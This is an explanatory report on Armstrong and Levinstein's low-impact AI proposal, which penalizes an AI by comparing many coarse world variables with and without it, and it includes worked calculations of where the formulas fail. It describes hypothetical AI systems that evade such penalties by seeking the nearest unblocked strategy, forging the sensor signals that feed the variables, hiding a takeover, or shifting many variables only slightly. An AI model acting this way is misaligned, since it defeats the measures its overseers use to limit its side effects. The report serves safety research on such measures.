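# Measuring an AI's impact by tracking many coarse variables of the world

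## What problem is a penalty on many world variables meant to solve?

An impact penalty lowers an AI's score according to how much the AI changes the world. AI safety researchers study such penalties as a way to keep a powerful AI from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. One early proposal calculates the penalty from a very long list of coarse variables, which are large-scale quantities, such as a country's GDP, that ignore microscopic detail. The AI estimates the values these variables will take if it runs and the values they would have taken if it didn't, and it loses points for the difference. The hope is that an AI that leaves millions of such quantities alone cannot have done anything terrible, even if nobody has explained to it what "terrible" means. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the idea in 2012 and developed it with the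 philosopher Benjamin Levinstein in a paper dated 2015.

### Simple goals and lists of prohibitions

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) begins with three goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in an email account, and cure one person's cancer. A weak AI would probably pursue these as its designers intended, because it can do little more than improve a factory or sort messages. A powerful AI could seize the resources of Earth, and then of other planets, to mass-produce paperclips. It could end spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the cancer by destroying every cell in the patient's body. Each of these plans satisfies the goal as written, and a paperclip goal with no upper limit requires the AI to seize all the resources it can.

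An everyday version of this problem appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. A user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The *Model Spec* instructs the assistant to ask when the user's intent is unclear and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects", meaning changes the AI causes that were not part of its task. Instructions like these rely on the model already having a fair idea of what people would mind. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a method that would work even with a goal as bare as "make paperclips".

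The obvious fix is to add prohibitions, such as telling the AI to make paperclips but not kill anyone. But the list has to grow with the AI's power, because the AI must also not imprison people, make them unhappy, or take away their sense of being free. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes programmers who give an AI the goal of human happiness. It tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to plan on giving people heroin, so they attach a penalty of 100 points to that. Each time they block a plan, the AI's search settles on the closest alternative: cocaine, then inventing a drug that is on no list, then building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying humans to do it, then an advertising campaign. Eventually the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds that it can alter human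 brains to produce their own opiates. Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the banned behaviour probably scored highly under the original goal, so a very similar behaviour will score nearly as highly.

Arbital expects patches to fail only when the AI is searching for whatever leads to its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list the alternatives, and the designers lack a complete statement of what they value there. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because one can check that no other square does the same job. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the article that a system which maximizes an explicit goal minus some ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", and that reasonable people would not build one. He thus agrees that patches fail, but his objection also extends beyond them, because he distrusts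 every hand-written stand-in for what people care about, and a list of world variables is arguably one.

This difficulty is related to the frame problem in older AI research, which is how to specify all the ways in which an action does *not* change the environment. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* illustrates the connection with a robot that carries a box across a room. Its designers don't want it to break a vase in its path, but they would have to specify that in its reward, along with countless other things that should not happen. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a general solution would let designers specify only what the agent should do.

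### The score

Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative is to leave the task as simple as it was and charge the AI for changing the world at all. The AI picks the plan with the highest total score

U = u − μR.

Here u is the task goal, the score for the job people gave the AI, before any penalty. R is the impact penalty, and the scaling factor μ sets how heavily impact counts against the task.

If the task goal u has no ceiling, the AI can always outweigh the penalty by scoring higher. For example, if each paperclip earns one point, a plan that yields a trillion paperclips outweighs any penalty below a trillion. The proposal therefore needs a bounded task goal, with a maximum score that is easy to come close to, so that extreme measures gain little. In the original 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong uses a goal whose score rises up to a thousand paperclips and stays flat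 after that. The penalty R is supposed to have no such ceiling.

Christiano explained the effect of this bound in the discussion under that post. If u ranges from 0 to 1, an AI that does nothing scores about 0 on the task and incurs a penalty of about 0, so its total is about 0. Any plan for which μR exceeds 1 has a negative total, which is worse than doing nothing. The AI will therefore never choose a plan whose impact it estimates at more than 1/μ. The penalty works as intended only if R is above 1/μ for a catastrophe and below it for ordinary work.

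In a follow-up, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), Armstrong compared three plans for an AI that earns 1 point if at least one paperclip exists and 0 otherwise, with μ in effect set to 1:

| Plan | u | R | u − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a paperclip or two and little else | close to 1 | close to 0 | close to 1 |
| Optimize the whole universe | very close to 1 | very high, if the measure works | well below 0 |

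The takeover gains only a sliver of extra certainty that the paperclip exists, and even a modest penalty outweighs a sliver.

A household example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows what μ does. A robot can save a little time by walking through a vase, and it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable μ, the penalty is larger than the small gain from the shortcut but smaller than the large gain from the omelette. Finding a suitable μ for a powerful AI is harder. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it step by step. They do not think this is especially safe, because the AI might do nothing for a million steps and then cause a disaster on the next one. For weaker agents, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that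 the system adjusts as the agent runs, with a formal guarantee on how often the agent oversteps.

### The switched-off baseline

Measuring an AI's impact requires a baseline, a world to compare its effects against. One option is the world as it was when the AI started. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) explain that this baseline gives the AI a reason to prevent changes caused by other people or the weather, because it is penalized for every departure from the starting state. Another option is the world that would result if the AI stopped acting from now on. But a self-driving car that stops acting halfway round a bend will crash, and this baseline would count the crash as the normal course of events.

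Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline the world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. They write X for the event that the AI comes on and ¬X ("not X") for the event that it stays off. Naiff and Goel point out that, with this baseline, an AI that has already had a large effect gains by reversing it, whatever harm the reversal does.

The AI must estimate the probability of various futures given ¬X. The probability of A given ¬X is P(A and ¬X) divided by P(¬X), which is undefined if the AI is certain to come on, because P(¬X) is then zero. So the designers send the start signal along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The chance of failure can be as small as the designers like, as long as it isn't zero, because a conditional probability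 does not depend on how likely the condition is. They almost always get a working AI, and ¬X still has a definite meaning.

In Armstrong's earlier, more roundabout versions, a "master" AI writes the source code of a "disciple" AI, and a random event may erase the code before anyone runs it. Armstrong explained in 2013 that the branching point should be a future chance event, because asking a working AI to imagine that it had never been on is "asking for trouble". Even with the wire, a difficulty remains. In a ¬X world the engineers would presumably notice that nothing had happened and press the button again, so the world "without" the AI would soon contain it. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and refer to other techniques for dealing with it.

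### Why exact worlds cannot be compared

Comparing the world with the baseline atom by atom fails because every action changes everything slightly. In 2012, Armstrong gave the example of a garden plant. If it had belonged to a different species, it would have affected the particles around it differently, and within eight minutes, the time light takes to reach the sun, the sun's atoms would be in different positions, which nobody minds. Armstrong and Levinstein write that it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been, but a great deal if the AI eliminates all humans.

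One possible penalty adds up the absolute differences between P(w|X) and P(w|¬X) over every possible world w, described down to the last particle, where X means that the AI is running. Each such world either contains the running AI, and so has zero probability given ¬X, or does not, and so has zero probability given X. Because no world has a positive probability in both cases, the differences always add up to 1 + 1 = 2. An AI that makes one paperclip therefore gets the same penalty as an AI that dismantles the Earth, so the penalty doesn't affect which plan the AI chooses.

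Armstrong proposes describing worlds more roughly, as physicists describe a gas by its pressure rather than by the positions of its molecules. The designers choose many coarse variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A possible world's "world vector" lists the values of all the chosen variables in that world. Worlds with the same world vector form a cell and count as the same.

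A cell can contain both worlds where X holds and worlds where ¬X holds. If the AI only bends a piece of wire in its box, the pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai may well be the same, to the precision anyone records, as if the signal had failed. The cell can therefore have a nonzero probability given X and given ¬X, and R grows with the difference between the two probabilities. Only the listed variables enter the penalty. The proposal protects everything else indirectly, on the theory that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing at least one of the millions or billions of variables on the list.

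### Measuring change without judging it

A list like this is meant to give a value-neutral measure of impact, one that uses no information about what people care about. A fall in child mortality counts the same as a rise. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that this is second best, since people want low *negative* impact, but they say nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time.

Other measures do use people's values. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also compares an AI's results with a world in which nobody deploys it, but scores both worlds by the designer's preferences, so that only a result worse than the baseline counts as harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a value-based penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Penalizing favours that harm that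 team cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours set up as traps, and cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty works there because the experimenters knew who could get hurt and how, which nobody knows for a superintelligent AI acting in the wider world.

Some value-neutral measures use auxiliary goals instead of tracking the state of the world. The AI does not pursue these goals, which serve only to test whether its actions change what it could achieve. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* generates such a goal at random, so the goal does not depend on anyone's preferences.

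*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives one reason why a penalty that ignores human values could still protect things people value: side effects tend to be bad on average, because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. Marklund and colleagues add that people have long arranged the world to suit themselves and still do, and that evolution adapted them to the parts they did not arrange, such as the oxygen in the air. A large change made without regard to this is more likely to make things worse than better.

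Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given another reason, which is that an instruction to have few side effects may be easier to convey than one to avoid bad effects. Saying which effects are *bad*, or which variables are *important*, requires conveying human values, which are complicated and full of special cases. A list of bad effects also covers only what its writers thought of, and it may fail when the AI becomes able to do something new. Yudkowsky hoped that "have few side effects" might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, but he added that nobody yet knew how to state that core. Victoria Krakovna, who has designed several impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably cannot be both value-neutral and useful.

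### From the 2012 post to the paper

In a 2012 post asking for help with the mathematics, Armstrong started from the idea that when a superintelligent AI is loose, its goal is the most important fact anyone can know about the future. If an AI has little impact, then knowing its goal should hardly matter. Armstrong thought a low-impact AI would give people time to correct errors and improve security. Under the heading "Twenty (million) questions", Armstrong suggested tracking the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the pesticides used on strawberries. Armstrong immediately added that the method was not foolproof, since an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping GDP unchanged.

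The list of variables was one of several candidates. In 2013 Armstrong thought it more promising to ask how much learning that the AI was on would improve one's predictions. He called the general aim "domesticity", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper with Levinstein keeps both ideas and adds others, including a test of whether a later observer could detect that the AI had ever run. Armstrong (2017) announced the paper in May of that year as a write-up of ideas the two had already had. The paper puts the list of variables first, increases the number of questions from twenty million to twenty billion, and gives a formula that turns them into a value for R.

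## How is the penalty calculated from a list of variables?

### From variables to cells

The designers choose the variables and how finely to record them. The AI then estimates how likely each combination of values is with and without itself in the world.

The designers have to leave out any variable too closely tied to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. They also have to give each variable a date, because the Shanghai stock exchange's closing value next Friday and its closing value a year later are different variables.

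Next, Armstrong and Levinstein divide each continuous variable into bins. They mention this step only in a footnote, but the method cannot work without it. Air pressure can take infinitely many values, and the probability of any exact value is zero whether or not the AI runs. Without bins, the two probabilities would always match, so the penalty would always be zero. A range such as 1,005 to 1,010 hectopascals has a probability above zero, and the AI can change that probability.

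The world vector of a possible world w, written V_w, then records which bin each variable falls into, and worlds with the same vector share a cell. If the AI had no effect on the listed variables, every cell would be as likely with it as without it, so P(V_w|X) would equal P(V_w|¬X) for every w. The paper's formula looks for the cell where these two probabilities are furthest apart:

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

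The AI estimates both probabilities itself, and it has to do so before subtracting one from the other. *The mathematics of reduced impact* uses a hurricane to explain why. Suppose the AI expects that running will cause a hurricane to strike a different place, but has no idea which. Its estimate of the chance that a hurricane strikes any given town is then about the same whether or not it runs, so the penalty is small. If the AI estimated the size of the difference directly, it would get a large number, because it knows that the hurricane will strike somewhere else.

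This formula limits R to at most 1, because the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein intend R to have no upper limit. If the task is worth up to 1 point, the scaling factor μ therefore has to be greater than 1. Otherwise, the AI could take complete control of the world and still gain more from the task than it loses to the penalty.

### A case with two variables

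Suppose an AI earns up to 1 point for making sure that a paperclip exists. The list has two variables, both for the same day: the air pressure in Dhaka, which is either low or high, and the Shanghai share index, which falls by more than 1%, stays within 1%, or rises by more than 1%. This gives six possible combinations, or cells. Without the AI, the pressure is low with probability 0.4 and high with probability 0.6, and the index falls, holds steady or rises with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The two variables are independent, so the probability of each cell is its pressure probability times its index probability.

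The AI can buy a little wire, which changes the index's probabilities to 0.2, 0.59 and 0.21. Or it can buy up the steel industry to be extra sure of making its paperclip, which changes them to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Neither plan affects the pressure in Dhaka.

| Cell | Without the AI | AI buys wire | Difference | AI buys steel industry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, index falls | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
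| Low pressure, index steady | 0.24 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Low pressure, index rises | 0.08 | 0.084 | 0.004 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| High pressure, index falls | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| High pressure, index steady | 0.36 | 0.354 | 0.006 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| High pressure, index rises | 0.12 | 0.126 | 0.006 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Each plan's R is the largest number in its difference column, which is 0.006 for the wire and 0.30 for the steel industry. If the wire plan scores 0.99 on the task, the steel plan scores 0.999, and μ is 5, then the wire plan's total is 0.99 − 5 × 0.006 = 0.96, and the steel plan's total is 0.999 − 5 × 0.30, or about −0.5. The AI therefore buys the wire, as its designers intended.

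If the index had been the only variable on the list, R for the steel plan would have been 0.5, because the chance of a rise goes from 0.2 to 0.7. Adding the pressure in Dhaka, which the AI does not affect, cut R to 0.30 by splitting the "index rises" cell into two smaller ones. In general, adding an independent variable that the AI does not affect multiplies R by the probability of that variable's most likely value (0.6 here).

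Suppose the designers add ten more variables of this sort, such as whether each of ten distant towns gets more rain than usual, with a probability of 0.5 each. R for the steel plan falls by a factor of 1,024, to about 0.0003. The steel plan's total is now about 0.9975, while the wire plan's is just under 0.99, so the AI buys the steel industry even though only the number of tracked variables has changed.

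Narrower bins also lower R. Suppose the index is equally likely to end the year anywhere in a 1,000-point range, and the AI confines it to the upper half. With two 500-point bins, the upper bin's probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so R is 0.5. With ten 100-point bins, each upper bin's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so R is 0.1. With a thousand one-point bins, R is 0.001, even though the AI's effect on the index is the same.

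### What happens as the list grows

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the list and soon exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. They expect this to make it rapidly harder for the AI to find a loophole, because it has to satisfy every constraint at once. But the cells' probabilities must add up to 1, so the more cells there are, the less probability each one tends to have, and the smaller the largest difference tends to be.

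The paper does not apply the formula to a long list, so the following calculation, like the small case above, is this report's own. It uses 100 independent yes/no variables, each with a 0.5 chance of "yes" without the AI and a 0.6 chance with it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and each has a probability of about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ without the AI. The cell that changes most is the one where all 100 answers are "yes", and its probability rises to 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. R is therefore about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, which is practically zero.

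But the AI has changed this world a lot. The expected number of yeses rises from 50 to 60, and the chance of getting 56 or more rises from 14% to 82%. With a million variables and the same shift in each, R is about 10⁻²²¹⁸⁴⁹.

An AI that forces all 100 variables to "yes" scores almost exactly 1. If it forces 80 of them and leaves the other 20 to chance, it scores about one in a million. So the published formula detects an AI that forces the future into one predictable outcome, but misses an AI that shifts many things part of the way. This gap is serious because Armstrong and Levinstein want the penalty to apply before the AI makes sweeping changes, while its influence is still partial. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to whatever values it liked.

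The formula can even miss a catastrophe that one of the listed variables measures. Suppose that 99 of the variables are coin flips the AI does not affect, and the last is whether more than a billion people are alive. The answer is certainly yes without the AI and certainly no with it. No cell is possible in both cases, but each possible cell has a probability of only 2⁻⁹⁹, so R is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰.

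In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong argued that if two worlds match on everything except the metal in the upper atmosphere, the penalty should treat them as no more alike than two worlds that differ on everything. He compared treating the first pair as more alike to a guard reporting that no camera shows an intruder except camera 5, which must be broken.

The designers would have to raise μ to at least 1.5 × 10²² for the penalty on the shift from 0.5 to 0.6 to exceed the value of a 1-point task. A plan with even a 1-in-10²¹ chance of fixing all 100 variables would then lose about 15 points, so the AI would probably do nothing. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a similar failure in another proposed penalty, a fraction whose denominator could come close to zero. An AI with that penalty would have put all its effort into reducing tiny probabilities of enormous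 penalties.

Armstrong and Levinstein add that "softer" versions of the maximum could work too. The standard way to soften a maximum is to raise every difference to some power p, add the results and take the p-th root. A very large p gives nearly the maximum, and p = 1 gives the plain sum. But Waggoner (2014) proves in *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* that for every p above 1, the measured difference between two distributions is small if both are spread thinly enough, even if they have no outcome in common. Only the plain sum avoids this problem. In the 100-variable example, p = 2 gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

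### Adding up the differences over all cells

The penalty in the 2012 post is the sum of |P(W|X) − P(W|¬X)| over every cell W. Statisticians call half of this sum the total variation distance. This distance is 0 when the two distributions agree on every cell and 1 when no cell is possible under both. It is about 0.69 for the 100 variables shifted from 0.5 to 0.6, and 1 for the world that loses its people.

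*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives two properties of the total variation distance that explain why the sum does better. First, the distance equals the largest difference in probability for any group of cells, whereas the published formula uses only single cells. In the 100-variable example, that group is "56 or more yeses", whose probability rises by 0.69. Second, merging cells never increases the distance, so splitting them never reduces it, and the designers cannot weaken the penalty by adding a variable. In the small case, the steel plan scores 0.5 whether or not the pressure in Dhaka is included.

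Suppose a fair coin flip decides which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best possible guesser, seeing only the outcome, names the right distribution with probability ½(1 + total variation). For the 100 variables, this probability is 84%. The summed penalty thus measures how easily an observer who saw only the listed variables could tell that the AI had run.

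A weakness of the total variation distance is that, on a long list, small changes in each variable can bring it close to its maximum of 1. Avital and colleagues give a formula for n independent yes/no variables that all move from probability p to probability q. Up to a constant factor, the distance is the smallest of three numbers: 1, n|p − q|, and √n |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)). For variables near 0.5, the third number is roughly √n |p − q|, so the distance grows with the square root of n until it levels off at 1.

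With a million variables, moving each one from 0.5 to 0.501 gives a distance of about 0.68, almost the same as moving 100 variables from 0.5 to 0.6. With a billion variables, moving each one to 0.501 gives a distance of practically 1, and so does moving each one to 0.6 or to certainty. Arbital points out that when all the available plans incur the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which one the AI chooses. The designers had the same problem with the summed difference between exact worlds, which is also at its maximum for every plan.

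Real-world variables depend on one another. The GDPs of neighbouring countries rise and fall together, for example, so a million such variables carry much less information than a million coin flips, and the sum would probably level off later than these figures suggest. But the dependence also makes the sum harder to compute. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2022) proves that computing the distance exactly is #P-complete even for independent variables. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody expects to find an efficient method. For variables that influence one another, the paper proves that even approximating the distance to within a given percentage is NP-hard. A rougher estimate, accurate to within a few hundredths, may be good enough for a penalty, and is easier to compute if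 the AI can sample possible worlds and work out the two probabilities of each.

### A separate penalty for each variable

The designers could also penalize each variable separately instead of using whole-world cells. For each variable, the AI compares the probability of each bin with and without the AI, adds up the absolute differences, and halves the total. It then adds up the results for all the variables. For a yes/no variable, the result is the size of the change in the probability of "yes". The table applies all three methods to a list of 100 yes/no variables.

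| What the AI does | Largest difference in any cell | Half the sum over cells | Sum over variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves all 100 variables from 0.5 to 0.6 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.69 | 10 |
| Forces all 100 from 0.5 to "yes" | about 1 | about 1 | 50 |
| Reverses one certain variable and leaves 99 coin flips alone | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1 | 1 |
| Makes all 100 coin flips come out the same way | about 0.5 | about 1 | 0 |

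The per-variable sum distinguishes small shifts from large ones however long the list is. With a million variables, moving each from 0.5 to 0.501 gives a penalty of 1,000, and moving each from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 100,000. The sum also takes little computation, because the AI doesn't have to consider combinations of values.

This method misses the change in the last row of the table, where the AI has arranged for the 100 answers to be all "yes" or all "no", with a probability of 0.5 for each outcome. The penalty is zero because every variable on its own is as uncertain as before, although the AI has reduced 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures to two. The designers could catch this by also applying the summed difference to every pair of variables, but there are 4,950 pairs for 100 variables and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion. An AI could also still link variables in threes without changing the joint probabilities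 of any pair.

This method also doesn't account for how certain a variable was beforehand. Kontorovich compares two cases. In the first, 100 events that would never have happened each get a 1% chance. In the second, 100 events with near-even chances each move from a probability of 0.495 to 0.505. The per-variable sum is 1 in both cases, but the total variation distance is 0.63 in the first and at most 0.1 in the second. If the events in the first case are disasters, there is now a 63% chance that at least one of them happens.

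The separate penalties must also be combined, and adding them up lets many small changes outweigh one terrible change. On the million-variable list, the harmless nudge scores 1,000, and the deaths of nearly everyone could score as little as 1 if they moved only one listed variable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose AI loses points for the total mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces less waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Giving each chemical its own variable would not prevent this if the AI added them up.

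The alternative is to take the largest of the separate penalties. This satisfies Armstrong's demand about camera 5, and it may be closer to what he had in mind in 2012, when he proposed taking the maximum deviation over all the measures. It also fits Armstrong and Levinstein's picture of a many-sided box that the AI has to stay inside. But once the AI has moved one variable by some amount, it can move all the others by the same amount without increasing the penalty.

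Armstrong wanted to take the maximum over time as well. Otherwise the AI could seize the world with nanotechnology and then rearrange it so that the variables looked normal by the time anyone compared them. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* replied that the world in a hundred million years will look very different whatever the AI does, because people will have used it for something, so the maximum would always be high. The commenter suggested giving later differences exponentially less weight.

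Unlike the cell-based formulas, a per-variable penalty can also depend on how far a variable moves. If GDP is just below the edge of a bin and the AI is sure to push it just over, the published formula can give the maximum penalty of 1, the same as for a total collapse. Arbital considers a penalty based on how far things are expected to move from where they would have been if the AI had done nothing. To use such distances, the designers need a common scale for percentages of GDP and hectopascals of pressure.

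*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) trains an agent in small simulated tasks to learn skills that each change one or more chosen variables. The agent loses reward if any other variable ends up different from where it started. The method divides each variable by its range so that none dominates the penalty. Methods that compare probabilities have been used less. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working impact penalty that compared the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions.

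### Why rough definitions are enough

All these formulas use the variables only to sort worlds into groups, so the designers do not have to define them precisely. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest defining the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire might carry noise or nothing. The definition still works, because the AI compares how likely each signal is with and without itself. If its plan would destroy the exchange, a silent wire becomes more likely, and a penalty that is sensitive to this variable rises even though nobody has told the AI what a stock exchange is. Nobody has to read the wire either, since the AI works from its own predictions.

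A goal must be defined much more precisely than a variable in the list. In 2012, Armstrong contrasted the list with the Open Source Wish Project, which tried to word wishes such as immortality so carefully that nothing could go wrong in granting them. Such wishes get longer and longer as their writers try to pin down terms they cannot define. In a list of variables, a slightly wrong definition of "iron" still works, provided it picks out something in the atmosphere that would change if the AI misbehaved. Armstrong thought he could define iron in terms of standard quantum mechanics in a few weeks, and that "love" would be far harder.

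A commenter replied that the hard part is making the AI care about the actual iron, since it might instead keep the reading of an iron sensor steady, or its own estimate of the iron. Designers who could make it care about the actual iron would already have solved much of the problem of making it care about what people want. Armstrong disagreed because they would need to define only physics and position, not human beings or their values. But he accepted that the method probably fails if the AI lacks a decent model of the world.

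This objection applies to the wire in Shanghai. The wire is easy to define because it is only a signal, but that also makes it easy to fake. An AI that closed the exchange and fed plausible numbers into the wire would leave the variable unchanged. *The mathematics of reduced impact* recommends either measuring the listed quantities in more varied ways, so that the AI would have more signals to forge, or giving the AI a good enough model of the world that its beliefs are about the exchange rather than the wire.

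## Which variables should be on the list?

### What makes a good variable

Almost anything could go on the list, because a tracked variable only has to sort possible worlds into groups. Armstrong and Levinstein want the variables to be as broad and diverse as possible, and they rule out any that are too directly connected with whether the AI is on.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" doesn't explain the choice of its four examples, but each seems to help detect a different way an AI could gain power. Heavy interference with the atmosphere would probably change the air pressure in Dhaka. Hardly anyone lives at the South Pole, so brighter nights there would suggest that somebody was building where few people would notice. An AI that took Jupiter's moons apart for raw material would change the rotation of Io. An AI that earned or spent enormous sums would probably move share prices in Shanghai.

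Diversity matters because related variables tend to move together. A hundred share indices cover more of the world than one, but an AI that can keep one steady has most of what it needs to do the same for the other ninety-nine. Share prices and a moon's rotation have almost nothing in common, so an AI would have to interfere in very different ways to hide a takeover's effects on both. In the 2012 discussion of the idea, Armstrong pictured variables from every type of natural and artificial process, in every niche of the Earth, in nearby space and on the internet.

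The four examples also differ in how predictable they are, which the criteria don't cover. Io always keeps the same face towards Jupiter, so its rotation speed is practically certain if the AI stays off, and any change would stand out. Nobody can predict where the Shanghai index will close a year from now, so an AI could move it considerably without changing the probabilities much. Adding Io would also barely weaken R under the paper's formula, whereas the less predictable pressure in Dhaka weakened it in the worked example.

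Armstrong and Levinstein see a benefit in unpredictability. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't think this should count as high impact, because many other small things could have swung the election. As with the hurricane in Armstrong's 2012 post, the AI can't foresee the result, so its penalty stays low. A list of chaotic variables therefore avoids penalizing accidents, but it is also slow to register deliberate changes. Small changes would register on a list of highly predictable variables, but these would largely be things like the motions of moons, and an AI could do a great deal of damage on Earth without affecting them.

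Armstrong's remark that "iron" is far easier to define than "love" suggests that people must also be able to write the variables down. He thought people could easily list thousands of such variables, whereas spelling out what we mean by "life" is very hard. But choosing variables because they are easy to define favours physical quantities and things people already count, and hardly anyone would care about a change in atmospheric iron for its own sake. The designers still have to judge which quantities a dangerous AI would disturb, and Armstrong later came to think that choosing well also takes some knowledge of human values.

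### Is an AI's electricity use still lost in the noise?

Listing the AI's own electricity meter would push the summed penalty to its maximum for every plan, because the meter shows whether the AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exclude it, but they would accept the electricity consumption of the entire "county" if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation. "County" may be a slip for "country", and the difference matters by 2026 because an AI's data center could use a noticeable share of a county's electricity.

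The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest sites. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. *The Silicon Prairie*, a local television report by ABC57, places the New Carlisle site in St. Joseph County, in the territory of the utility Indiana Michigan Power.

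Indiana Michigan Power (2026) reports that demand across its Indiana territory peaked at about 2,800 megawatts in 2024 and should pass 7,000 around 2030. The US Energy Information Administration's monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the country will generate 4,539 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2026, an average of about 518,000 megawatts.

| Total | Megawatts | New Carlisle's computing capacity as a share |
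|---|---|---|
| Utility's Indiana peak, 2024 | 2,800 | 37% |
| Utility's Indiana peak, around 2030 | over 7,000 | up to 28%, at the site's planned 1,925 megawatts |
| US average generation, 2026 | 518,000 | 0.2% |

These shares assume that every chip runs at full power, and they leave out cooling. Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads at Amazon's sites would raise the 37% to about 44%. Epoch AI's estimates are also rough, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Even so, a load of this size is too large to be noise in the utility's total, and it must be a larger share of the total for St. Joseph County alone. Indiana Michigan Power's *2024 Integrated Resource Plan* (2025) forecasts that very large customers, mainly big data centres, will account for about 60% of its Indiana peak by the end of 2030.

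A single site is still too small to see in the national total. In July 2026, Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reported that EIA expected US electricity consumption to grow by 3.0% in 2027. In November, EIA expected generation to grow by 1.2%. Consumption and generation are separate series, but they move closely together, so most of the gap is probably a revision to the forecast. The gap is about nine times New Carlisle's share of the national total.

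### One AI or the whole industry?

The data centre exists whether or not one particular AI's start signal arrives. If the signal doesn't arrive, the operators will probably give the chips other work, since a site can run many jobs at once, and the county's electricity consumption will hardly change. In that case, the county's total passes the test after all. It fails if the AI needs the entire site and the site would otherwise sit idle. The designers therefore need to know what else the machines would be doing before they decide whether to list a county's electricity consumption.

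The same distinction applies to GDP, which was on Armstrong's 2012 list. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare 2026 with a world without the data centre boom. By the third quarter, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. Adding the stock market gains that came with it brings the figure to 0.6%. Almost none of this increase was caused by any single run of an AI, because the construction was finished before that run's start signal was sent. A designer who counted the 0.3% as part of each new AI's impact would be penalizing it for other people's investments.

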